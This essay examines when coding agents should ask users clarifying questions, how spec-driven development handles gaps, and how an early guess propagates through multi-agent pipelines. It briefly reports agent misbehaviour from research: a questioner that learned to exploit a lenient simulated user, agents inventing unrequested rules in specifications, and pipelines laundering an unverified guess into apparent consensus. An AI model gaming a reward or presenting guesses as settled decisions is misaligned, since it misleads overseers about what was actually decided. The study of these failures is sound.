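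CLARITI and GPT-5 performed about equally well, differing by three bugs, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable. With a = 0.37 instead of 0.7, the question about the eight-hour mistake is worth 0.30 hours, just more than the time it takes to ask. The share that real users could answer may be higher or lower, because they may know things that never made it into the report, or not know things that a developer added to it.

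Vijayvargiya and colleagues also claim that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless text. When they trained CLARITI without a reward for answerability, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than with no questions. But GPT-5 nano's questions scored almost the same for answerability (0.339 versus 0.341) and led to 29.6% of bugs being fixed, so something other than answerability must account for part of the drop.

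### A separate agent that watches for gaps

An agent busy searching files, editing code and reading test results may pay little attention to what the user left out. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used one agent to work on the code and another to watch for missing information and decide when to ask. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, the pair resolved 69.4% of incomplete GitHub issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask.

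The pair asked more questions on harder issues. A blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports from the paper's June revision that the pair asked on 68.8% of issues, averaging 3.06 questions on each of them. It resolved 76.9% of the issues where it asked nothing, against 77.6% for an agent that could not ask, so not asking on those issues barely lowered its resolution rate.

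The same figures can be used to estimate how much the other questions helped. The agent that could not ask questions resolved 54.8% of all issues, which works out to about 44% of those on which the pair asked questions. The pair resolved 66% of these. It asked roughly three questions on each, so the gain of about 21 percentage points comes to 0.07 additional issues resolved per question.

Better timing may explain part of the pair's advantage. The pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages of a job, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when using the answer may mean undoing work. Asking everything at the start isn't ideal either, because an agent sometimes needs to read the code before it knows what to ask.

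Asking more questions did not help much. With Kimi K2.6, the pair asked on 87% of issues and averaged 8.71 questions, but again resolved 69.4%.

It is unclear how well the method transfers. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with four other models on ClarifyCodeBench, the set of short programming problems from which people had removed facts by hand. Systems using it asked only 23.6% of the key questions, slightly more than the 19.3% for models that decided by themselves. The test may understate the method's benefit, because these problems have no repository to explore and so gave the second agent little activity to watch.

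The near-complete recovery in *Ask or Assume?* is also partly due to its tasks, over half of which an agent could resolve without asking anything. In *HiL-Bench*, an agent can't pass a task unless it finds every missing fact. Trinh, Luu and colleagues report that agents with complete information solve 80–90% of its tasks in at least one of three attempts, while agents that have to ask a person for the missing facts solve about 30%. In the rule's terms, p is close to zero for these tasks.

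### Picking the questions that change the outcome

HiL-Bench also penalises agents for asking too many questions, which Li and colleagues' efficiency score did not. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of the precision and recall of an agent's questions. An agent that finds four of five missing facts by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

Fang and colleagues propose asking a question only if its possible answers would lead to different programs. Their system, CONTRA, lists many candidate questions and writes two plausible answers to each. It drops questions that the requirement already settles or that are unrelated to the program's behaviour. For each remaining question, it has the model write three programs per answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, at least two of the three programs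 for each answer produce the same output, and that output differs between the two answers.

For the refund sentence, three programs would return the price paid and three would withdraw the discount. The two groups would refund different amounts for any return that takes an order below $100. Mu and colleagues' method missed gaps that every program filled in the same way. CONTRA improves on this by forcing the model to build the alternative, even if the model would never have chosen it, but the model still has to generate the question.

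Averaged over four models, CONTRA asked 38.0% of the key questions on ClarifyCodeBench, and 45.4% of the questions it asked were useful. Its F1 was 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the best alternative. However, the owner may not care about a difference in the programs' output. For example, the programs could differ in how they round a figure that nobody reads, and CONTRA would still keep the question.

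Another approach is to choose the question that should reduce uncertainty the most. Let G be the user's true goal. The entropy of G measures how uncertain the agent is about it:

H(G) = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

Two equally likely refund rules have an entropy of 1 bit. If one is 90% likely, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. A question that settles which of two equally likely rules applies has an expected gain of 1 bit. Asking about the colour of the refund button does not reduce the entropy over the rules, so its expected gain is zero.

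This measure has no term for L. An agent that maximises it would ask about two equally likely column orders (1 bit) before checking which customer records to delete, if it were 90% sure of its guess (0.47 bits). Information gain can help an agent choose questions, but the agent also needs to weigh the consequences of a wrong guess.

Calculating a question's information gain over every goal a user might have is impractical. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate it during training, when they know the true goal. They measure the probability the model assigns to the text of that goal before and after each question and answer, and reward the increase, giving zero when the model asks nothing.

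Their tests used simulated customer service. Across five agents, the trained questioner raised the success rate by 3.7% and added an average of 0.3 steps per conversation. In one comparison with a small model, the result depended on how questions were rewarded. The agent completed 15.4% of tasks with no questions and 17.8% with questions trained on information gain. It completed only 13.2% when a judge model rewarded questions for their quality instead, so well-written questions can evidently waste time. The test set contained 165 tasks, however, so these differences amount to only a few tasks.

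The method has another weakness for software, because the questioner decides whether to ask after seeing the result of an action, such as a failed request. A program that refunds $36 runs without an error, so the result would not prompt a question.

### Remembering earlier answers

An agent can also save the user's time by remembering what she said in earlier sessions. If the shop owner has already decided that returns cancel the discount, an agent building an exchange feature shouldn't have to ask again. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* introduces CAPA, a benchmark for this ability. The paper compares 12 models with and without a record of the same user's earlier sessions, measuring how often they succeed, both overall and on the first turn, and how many turns they need. It also proposes a lightweight way to control how the model uses that history.

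A remembered answer can go out of date. Let s be the probability that it still applies. Checking it is worthwhile if a(1 − s)L > c, the same rule with s in place of p. With the original values of a and c, if an old answer is 95% likely to hold and a mistake would waste 8 hours, checking saves an expected 0.28 hours, just above c. If a mistake would waste only one hour, the agent should rely on its memory.

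A stale memory can be harder to catch than an ordinary guess because the agent has a record that appears to settle the matter, so it has no reason to report an assumption. The owner may also have meant her answer only for one project or one kind of customer. Storing each answer with its date, its scope and the name of the person who gave it would help, especially if the agent mentions the old decision when it relies on it. The owner could then correct the decision without answering a new question.

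### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's study covers about half a million interactive sessions with Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

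Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Claude also stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), request credentials or access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%). The data don't show how many of the choices between approaches needed the owner's decision and how many were technical details that the agent could have settled.

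Users' interruptions give some idea of what the agent failed to ask. In the largest group, 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 5%, they changed the requirements partway through. New users interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let every action go ahead without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They apparently prefer to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which is possible only when they are watching and can see the mistake.

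The wait for an answer must vary a lot between sessions. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still at the keyboard. One in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and by then many users would have moved on to something else. Anthropic did not report how long users took to reply, how often their answers were usable, or whether the answers improved the result, so a and c remain unmeasured. Claude also did all the classifying in the study.

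Experiments with simulated users can't fill that hole. The simulated users in LHAW and *Asking What Matters* had the complete task, replied immediately, never got annoyed, and didn't change their minds. LHAW's user told the agent to use its own judgment only when a question had missed the gap, so it added a hint each time. A helpful simulated user can also distort training. Deng and colleagues found that when theirs revealed the goal in response to generic questions, the questioner learned to exploit this, so they switched to a stricter one that answered only specific, relevant questions.

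A real shop owner might reply "whatever you think", contradict what she said last week, or realise what she wants only after seeing $36 on the screen. SWE-Interact, a benchmark from Scale Labs, simulates some of this with a user who starts with a vague request, reveals requirements gradually, inspects the agent's work and adds new constraints. The best models solve about 50% of the tasks when they get all the requirements in one message, but only 25% when they work with this simulated user. Part of that drop comes from having to revise earlier work rather than from poor questioning. Still, the results suggest that working with real users is harder than asking a single round of questions at the start when the user already knows all the requirements.

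## Whether fuller specifications remove the need to guess

If an agent asks questions only when it reaches a gap, the person who could answer may be busy with something else. Spec-driven development moves the questions to the start, so that the owner and the agent agree on a written specification before the agent builds from it. How much guessing this prevents depends on whether writing the specification exposes the gaps, and on who fills them.

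### From proposal to archive

Díaz and colleagues describe a typical cycle with three phases:

1. *Proposal.* Someone writes a light specification for one change, and the team enriches it until ambiguities and edge cases surface. For the shop's refund rule, this could mean working through sample returns until somebody tries one that takes an order below $100.
2. *Apply.* The agent derives the code and tests from the text without improvising beyond it. If it meets an ambiguity, it stops and consults someone.
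3. *Archive.* The team commits the verified specification to the repository, and the specifications for later changes refer back to it.

The cycle repeats for each change, so nobody has to specify the whole system in advance. If the code and the specification disagree, the specification counts as correct. The team must then rebuild the code or openly amend the specification.

Díaz and colleagues also distinguish two levels of specification. A system specification holds the standing rules for every change, often in a file that agents load at the start of each session. A feature specification covers one change. A decision's level affects whether later agents see it. An agent building exchanges will see the rule "returns can cancel the discount" if it is in the system specification, but may never see it if it is only in the archived feature specification for refunds.

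The rule to stop and consult works only if the agent notices the ambiguity. Agents in Ambig-SWE often continued without asking, so a team can't rely on agents to catch gaps in the proposal during the apply phase.

### What the tools do with an open point

According to GitHub, each phase of Spec Kit produces a Markdown file that the next phase uses. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) makes the user responsible for checking each file, including for "omissions or edge cases the AI missed". The toolkit also has a clarification command, which SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify* listing describes as asking up to five targeted questions about underspecified areas and writing the answers into the specification. GitHub's *Spec Kit* documentation includes an optional extension for developing ideas before they are specified, which ends in a decision to go ahead, clarify or drop the idea.

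The drafting step is more permissive. In one version of its instructions, GitHub tells the agent to "make informed guesses based on context and industry standards" and allows at most three "needs clarification" markers. The instructions list three conditions for using a marker: the choice significantly affects the scope or the user's experience, several reasonable interpretations have different implications, and no reasonable default exists. The original list has no "and" or "or" between the conditions, so it is unclear whether one is enough or all three must hold. In the refund example, the two interpretations lead to different refund amounts, but $36 also looks like a reasonable default. The agent would therefore mark the gap if one condition is enough, and guess if all three are required.

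OpenSpec, made by Fission AI, keeps two kinds of specification. A change specification describes one piece of work. When the work is done, the tool merges it into a capability specification, which describes how that part of the system now behaves. The agent should raise open questions in the proposal or, failing that, stop when it meets them while building. OpenSpec also has a command that checks the code against the change, but the check can't expose the refund gap, because a program that pays $36 is consistent with "refund returned items". *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ambiguous requirements in general.

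Amazon's Kiro divides the work into documents for requirements, design and tasks. The owner can best settle the refund rule in the requirements document, before a formula appears in the design. Sources disagree about what happens to the documents afterwards. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) classes Kiro as a tool whose specifications are gone once the feature ships. Agarwal and colleagues report, based on the tools' documentation, that Kiro updates one specification per feature. If a team deletes the requirements document, the next agent has to infer the refund rule from the code.

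### Marking a gap in the text

A specification doesn't have to settle every point if it shows which points are open. The Thoughtworks article does this with labels. In its example of a report export, the file format is labeled confirmed because approved notes require it. Exporting every matching record, not just the visible page, is labeled assumed because only the AI suggested it. Whether to remove rows that look like duplicates is labeled unknown.

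Programming-language standards have used a different set of labels for decades. The C standard is the best-known case:

- *Implementation-defined* behaviour is a choice that each compiler's makers must document, such as the result of shifting a negative number to the right.
- *Unspecified* behaviour is a choice among permitted possibilities that nobody has to document, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments.
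- *Undefined* behaviour is behaviour on which the standard places no requirements at all, such as what happens when a signed integer grows too large for its storage.

Compiler writers make full use of the last category. Because signed integer overflow is undefined, a compiler may assume that x + 1 is always greater than x and delete a programmer's overflow check.

| Label | What an implementer may do | For the shop's refund |
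|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Build it as written | Pay by the rule the owner chose |
| Assumed | Treat any code as provisional, and keep the rule out of the acceptance criteria until the owner confirms it | Pay $36 in a draft version, flagged for the owner |
| Unknown | Ask whoever owns the decision | Leave the formula unwritten |
| Implementation-defined | Choose, and document the choice | Pay $36 or $28, and say which in the manual |
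| Unspecified | Choose any permitted result, without documenting it or being consistent | Pay $36 on one return and $28 on the next |
| Undefined | Anything | Charge the customer's card |

The Thoughtworks labels record whether anyone has made a decision. The C standard uses "unspecified" where the committee decided to let compiler writers choose. An agent that treats an unknown as unspecified in this sense therefore assumes it may choose, although nobody has given it permission.

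The C standard also treats any behaviour it doesn't explicitly define as undefined. Compiler writers know this convention, and programmers are expected to know it. But a shop owner who writes one sentence about returns doesn't mean that any refund is acceptable, so a team that borrows these labels should not adopt the same default. "Implementation-defined" seems the most useful label, because the agent can choose something like the wording of a log message, record its choice and proceed.

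### Rules that nobody asked for

Labels help only if the drafter applies them correctly, and the drafter is usually an agent. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed supplied the intent, had agents write the specifications, and reviewed the result. An agent drafting the specification in the Thoughtworks example can therefore add a line such as "remove duplicate records", and readers have less reason to question a finished sentence than a blank.

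GitHub's answer is the user's review at each checkpoint. In practice, most of the tool users in Agarwal and colleagues' interviews read specifications only in part or gave the review to another agent. The people who read them in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In a sample of 266 active and popular public repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single recorded author, and bots had written 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. (People may of course have discussed the files elsewhere.)

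An agent's draft can also expose a gap. Some practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that a draft showed them how the agent had understood them and what they had not yet decided. One reads each draft asking "is that what I want?" An owner who does this may notice that she hasn't decided how to handle duplicates, which she would probably miss if she skimmed.

Models also write wrong rules when the requirement has no gap. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), agents turned programming-contest problems into formal specifications, which are precise enough for a machine to check programs against. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of them right, and GPT-5.3-Codex got 57.8%. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, it could solve 153 in Python. In such cases, a team that always trusts the specification over the program would replace a correct program with a wrong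 one.

One remedy is to make the agent ask questions before it drafts. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities in machines such as cars and robots may change over time. One component checks for missing times, numbers and conditions, another checks for ambiguous wording, and the system questions the user until neither check finds a problem. Human evaluators judged that it clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

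Their worked example shows what can still go wrong. The user writes that between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks by how much (0.5), then asks when the 30 seconds start (the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2). It then considers the requirement clear and writes

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

F means "at some moment in this interval" and G means "throughout this interval". The clarified text says that x₂ "will decrease 0.5", which could mean falling by 0.5 or falling below 0.5. The formula uses "below", though nobody asked the user which was meant. As printed, the formula also covers the first 30 seconds of the recording instead of the 30 seconds after x₁ crosses 0.2, which contradicts the user's second answer.

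Writing a requirement in formal notation exposes some gaps, because nobody can complete the formula without a number. But people can still overlook cases that the formula doesn't mention, and either the owner or the agent could supply the number.

### What a longer specification costs

Specifications move effort from building to planning. Agarwal and colleagues quote a team on Reddit whose specification-first runs took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). After months of use, the team could not prove that the code had improved. Other practitioners reported less debugging and rework, but they couldn't tell whether this came from the specifications or from improvements in the models over the same period.

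Longer specifications are also harder to review. *The Spec Growth Engine* puts Spec Kit's output at roughly eight files per specification, with extensive checklists, and several practitioners found long agent-written specifications hard to read. Reviewers are more likely to miss an invented rule in a long document than in a paragraph, so adding text to remove gaps can weaken the review meant to catch bad guesses.

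Someone also has to keep a fuller specification current. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that says sessions expire after 30 minutes, although a later change deliberately made it 60. An agent that reads the old line will find a clear but wrong answer, which is worse than a gap because the agent has no reason to ask. The risk grows with the amount of detail. A model's labels for 1,000 specifications suggest that 77.6% of those in the repository sample include implementation detail. Three quarters of these name things such as classes, file paths or library versions, which can change while the program's behaviour stays the same.

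Most practitioners therefore skip specifications for small tasks and write them mainly for large new features. But the size of a change is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong guess would do. The refund formula, for example, takes only one line. Some interviewees instead decided by risk or uncertainty, which makes more sense if specifications are meant to prevent guesses.

Exhaustive instructions also spoil tests of an agent's judgement. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent will notice that the 50-cent case from earlier ends with a customer owing the shop money for returning something. If the instructions include "never charge a customer for a return", the agent only has to obey. If they omit that rule, it is unfair to fail every program that charges the 50 cents, because nothing prohibited the charge. Benchmark designers who want fair tests therefore tend to add the rule.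 Their scores then measure performance on unusually complete specifications, which the agent's users will seldom write.

### Which gaps to settle first

Advocates of specifications can reply that a team doesn't need to settle every gap. The Thoughtworks author thinks that a list of 40 open questions helps about as little as a document with 40 hidden assumptions, and would settle early only the gaps that affect scope, permissions or meaning. For the requirement "customers can cancel a return", the team can leave the wording of the confirmation message until later, but it should decide early whether a customer can still cancel after the courier has collected the parcel, and what happens to a refund already under way.

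By this test, the shop should settle its refund rule first, because the answer changes what "refund" means. The test also fits the earlier calculation, in which asking is worthwhile when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Under this test, agents still choose the less important details, and they can report those choices as assumptions.

However, the test can sort only the gaps that somebody has found, and some important ones look minor. A tie-breaking rule may seem like a technical detail, but it decides who gets the last theatre seat when two people request it at the same moment. In ClarifyCodeBench, models were especially bad at asking about such rules. Nobody knows how far it is best to refine an intention before delegating it, either. Wang and Liu propose an answer, but they present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

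### What controlled comparisons have found

No published controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare Spec Kit, Kiro or OpenSpec with plain prompting. Díaz and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed study that had measured the effects of spec-driven development as a team practice. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 engineers in three teams, but states that it was not a controlled experiment. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) includes a comparison in which extra checks against the repository raised the share of solved issues from 56.5% to 58.2% on a standard set of 300. Both versions wrote specifications first, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing them helps.

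The closest experiment is by Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. In it, 72 people trained in requirements engineering wrote a short Python program with ChatGPT-4o. One task was to suggest meeting times, and the other was to check whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 24. The first group could start prompting immediately. The second had to fill in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third had a longer template that also asked for invariants (conditions that must always hold), prohibited behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

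| Specification written first | Average tests failed, out of 33 | Invariant tests failed | Tests failed through unsupported assumptions | Error in participants' predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.54 | 92.7% | 58.3% | 22.8 points too high |
| Short template | 19.67 | 85.4% | 49.5% | 5.7 points too high |
| Long template | 11.38 | 31.5% | 23.6% | 22.2 points too low |

The short template made little difference. The long one nearly halved the failures, but a typical program still failed a third of the tests, and only one program passed them all. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The three groups differ clearly in a simple comparison (p < 0.001), but the long template's advantage over no specification is not statistically significant in a model that adjusts for the task and corrects for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

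Participants could not ask anyone what the owner wanted. The meeting task referred to "typical working hours" without specifying them, so a participant who wrote "8:00 to 18:00" in the template was guessing, as ChatGPT would have been. Onagh and Nayebi based their hidden tests partly on "plausible domain rules", so a participant with different but reasonable rules could fail. The long template therefore moved guesses from the model to a person more than it removed them. The person's guesses, or at least the thought behind them, matched the researchers' expectations better than the model's did. In a real project, the person filling in the template may be the owner, and the entries would then be decisions instead of guesses.

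Onagh and Nayebi also conclude that explicit specifications improved people's judgement of the code, but the table supports a narrower claim. People with the long template were too cautious by about as much as people with no specification were too confident. Excess caution is the safer mistake before a release, although it leads to extra checking.

Their ranking of which headings matter most is less reliable. Failures were more common when specifications included acceptance criteria, and they suggest this is because such criteria appear in harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that the short template has a heading for acceptance criteria and the long one, as printed, does not.

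*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) supports the view that content matters more than format. It compares tests that a model writes from a specification with tests from a strong baseline that doesn't use the specification. On three Claude models, the specification raised the share of correct programs by 38 percentage points. With the specification written as a plain paragraph, the model found 27 of 30 bugs, while a model that planned its tests without the specification found 2. The tests based on the specification rejected no correct code, while the baseline tests rejected 33% of it. Another method found 28 of the bugs but invented requirements not in the specification. These results show how useful a decision is once it is in the text, but the experiment supplied the specification, so it can't show how often a team would manage to write one.

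Much of the benefit might also come from thinking the task through before delegating it. Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that their results include the effect of planning and reflection. Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment to separate that effect from the effect of giving the agent a specification. Some developers would write a specification and give it to the agent, some would write one and withhold it, and others would write none. If writing a specification and withholding it helps nearly as much as sharing it, an agent that conducts a good interview with the owner before starting could provide most of the benefit without leaving eight files to maintain.

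## How an early guess passes from agent to agent

Suppose the shop owner skips the interview and gives a pipeline of four agents only her one sentence saying that the shop refunds returned items. The first agent writes the specification. It considers both refund rules, decides that most shops return what the customer paid, and writes "refund the price paid". The customer who returns one of her three items will get $36 instead of $28.

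The builder reads that line and writes a formula that calculates a payment of $36. The line has only one sensible reading, so the builder has nothing to ask about and no assumption to report. The tester reads the code to see what it does and writes a test that expects $36. The reviewer compares the specification, the code and the test, finds that they agree, and approves the change.

Only the first agent guessed about the refund rule. The other agents did little wrong, except that the tester took its expected amount from the code it was supposed to test. The three documents behind the approval all repeat the first agent's guess, which the owner never saw, so their agreement makes the approval look better supported than it is.

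### What the hand-offs leave out

Most of the information is lost at the first hand-off. The builder can't tell whether the owner dictated "refund the price paid" or an agent made it up. It doesn't learn about the $28 rule either, and it can't reach the owner because only the first agent deals with her.

Restoring only one of these things would not help much. A builder that could message the owner would have no reason to, because it wouldn't know there was anything to ask. A builder that knew both rules but couldn't reach her could only guess again. If the specification marked the refund rule as uncertain without giving the alternative, the builder would have to work out what the doubt was about.

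At the last hand-off, the reviewer gets a passing test with nothing to show that its $36 came from the builder's formula.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with how agents pass on their work. An agent may have been almost evenly split between two options or nearly certain of one, but it hands over the same sentence in both cases. The next agent can judge how risky the sentence looks, but it can't recover how unsure the first agent was. The paper mainly argues a position but includes some experiments. In every model tested, the receiving agent was less overconfident when it also got a signal of the sender's uncertainty.

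An agent can pass on only the doubts it has, so if the first agent had never thought of the $28 rule, even a perfect record of its reasoning would not mention it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a related result from tests in which a chain of agents had to discover the rules of artificial worlds. Longer notes to the next agent helped, but rewording the request for a note did not. The same note-writing agent did far better once it could read the record of earlier observations. If this carries over to software, giving every agent the owner's original sentence may help more than telling the first agent to mention its uncertainties.

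### A pipeline that lists its resolved ambiguities

Some designs do ask for a record. Xu and Tai (2026), in *Meta-Agent*, present a system that takes a description of a task and builds a team of agents for it. Their most detailed software example is a team that completes short Python functions. Each function comes with a signature, which names its inputs, and a docstring, which describes what it should do. The team has four members:

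1. A specification analyst turns the signature and docstring into a "fully structured, unambiguous specification".
2. A strategy planner chooses an algorithm.
3. A code synthesizer writes the function.
4. A code verifier checks it and returns PASS or FAIL.

The analyst must output a list of the ambiguities it resolved, with a justification for each. For example, if the docstring is unclear about how to break ties, the list must include a "safe resolution". This is better than the shop's pipeline, where the first agent left no record.

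The list has very little effect on the rest of the work. Xu and Tai specify each agent's inputs, and the planner's do not include the list. The synthesizer and the verifier each receive a "spec document" from the analyst, which may or may not contain the list. No later agent has instructions to question a resolution. The verifier must fail code that alters the signature, omits a check for an edge case stated in the docstring, or imports a third-party library. The agents' only tools search the web and generate files, so none can ask the user anything.

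It isn't clear where the refund rule would go in this design. The analyst also outputs a list of behavioural rules, which should contain only explicit rules from the docstring. If the analyst followed that instruction, "refund the price paid" would appear only among the resolved ambiguities. The planner doesn't receive those, so it might plan for a $28 refund. If the analyst copied its choice into the behavioural rules, the planner would treat it as a rule the owner had written. The design handles edge cases better, because the analyst labels each one "explicit" or "implied" and the planner receives those labels.

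Meta-Agent can trace a failure back to an earlier agent. In one of Xu and Tai's examples, the code uses "less than or equal to" where the docstring requires "less than", because the analyst overlooked the difference. The system then reruns the analyst with feedback. This process starts only when a check fails. The docstring in this example contains the right answer, but a $36 refund would pass every check and so would not trigger the process.

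The team's results don't show whether its resolutions are what users would want. Meta-Agent solved 96.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, with GPT-4o-mini and 99.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hidden tests decide the score, so the analyst's choices evidently matched the behavior the tests check for. But the exercises have been public since 2021, so a model may have learned the expected answers in training. Meta-Agent also designs a new team for each task, so another team might pass the list to all its agents.

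*TraceDev* (2026) describes another pipeline that settles ambiguities at the start. Its first agent rewrites use cases, short accounts of how people will use a program, before a second agent designs the software. A parser checks that the rewritten text follows a fixed grammatical pattern. This is a reasonable way to catch sentences that omit who performs an action, one of the problems the pipeline is meant to prevent. But "the shop refunds the price paid" and "the shop withdraws the discount" are both grammatical, so this kind of check can't determine which one the owner wants.

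### How false statements survive later stages

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how well errors survive in a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's output. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions, typically by changing a dollar amount by 15% to 40%. They then tried to detect the errors in each agent's output using GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

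| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop came at the first hand-off, when the analyst turned the raw figures into ratios and growth rates. A checker can compare a raw figure directly with a filing, but it has to work backwards from a growth rate to find the false number behind it.

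Singh and Pawar model this as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of escaping depends only on its current form. The error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then becomes part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. They estimated the chances of escape from a second experiment, in which a program checked the figures after each of the first three agents and passed corrections to the next agent. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, so the model predicts that 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6% of errors will survive all three.

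In fact, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 60.7% without any checks and 58.4% with a single check at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether a pipeline has them at all. The comparison with the end check doesn't support this, because that check could flag errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced survival however many it found. In their first experiment, the program still detected 67.1% of the errors in the final report, so a late check that could send the report back might have done much better than 58.4%. The case for checking early is still good, but it rests on the falling detection rates.

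The model also assumes that each check gives an independent chance of catching an error. If that were true, only 10.6% of the errors would have got past all three checks. The actual figure was 23.1%, barely less than the 24.6% that got past the first check alone. The second and third checks mostly found errors that the first had already caught, which makes sense because all three used the same method and had trouble with the same things, such as numbers that an agent had written in a different format.

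In that pipeline, the later agents had no access to the filings, so they could not have corrected the researcher. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a hand-off in which the receiver did have the evidence. One model sent a draft answer to another, which also received material such as text passages or the structure of a database. The test used five receiving models and five sets of questions, one of which involved writing database queries.

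The receivers could reach the right answer from the evidence alone in 2,667 cases, counting each model's attempt at each question as one case. When they also saw the draft, they got 297 of these wrong, or 11.1%. The 32% in the paper's abstract is the highest rate for any combination of model and question set. Both figures understate the influence of a wrong draft, because they include cases in which the draft was right. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the changed answers and found that in 77 the receiver had adopted the sender's specific mistake.

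The obvious remedies did not work. Neither calling the draft unverified tool output nor telling the receiver to prioritize the evidence made a detectable difference. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft didn't protect its correct answers. Isolating the agents would be worse, because removing a correct draft lowered the receivers' accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points.

Errors don't always persist through a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of models on general knowledge questions. In chains of three, the score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models seem to have removed some true claims along with the false ones. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers,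 whereas Singh and Pawar's agents saw only the last output. That may help explain why the errors shrank, but the two studies also used different tasks and measures, so we can't tell from comparing them.

### Why a guess is harder to catch

These three studies are about false statements that evidence can refute. In one of Singh and Pawar's examples, the researcher's output gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion when they were $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing can see the mistake, but no such document exists for the refund rule. Singh and Pawar's checks worked because the program had the correct figures. A similar check on the shop's specification would need the owner's decision, which the pipeline doesn't have.

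Comparing the specification with the owner's original sentence would not disprove the guess either, because refunding the price paid is one way to refund a returned item. But it could show that nothing the owner wrote supports a particular amount, so the rule would stay marked as assumed under Thoughtworks' labels.

This kind of check works best on the specification. The builder's code is full of choices that the owner never made and doesn't need to make, such as the names of variables. A reviewer who asked for the source of every line of code would bury the question about the refund rule among hundreds of trivial ones.

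Guesses are also harder to spot because agents tend to choose plausible ones, such as a $36 refund. When Singh and Pawar tested four other models on the researcher's output, the models detected 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which more often stayed within a believable range.

A guess is less dangerous than a planted error in one respect, though, because it may be right. If the shop did want to pay $36, the owner got the correct result without having to answer a question.

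### Evidence from coding agents

A search found no studies that follow a guess about a requirement through a software pipeline. The closest evidence comes from research on how coding agents communicate and what they do when documents conflict.

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. The agents worked at the same time on separate copies of the code and could message each other. Khatua and colleagues then merged the agents' changes and ran the tests for both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Across all five models tested, the average drop from one agent to two was about 30%.

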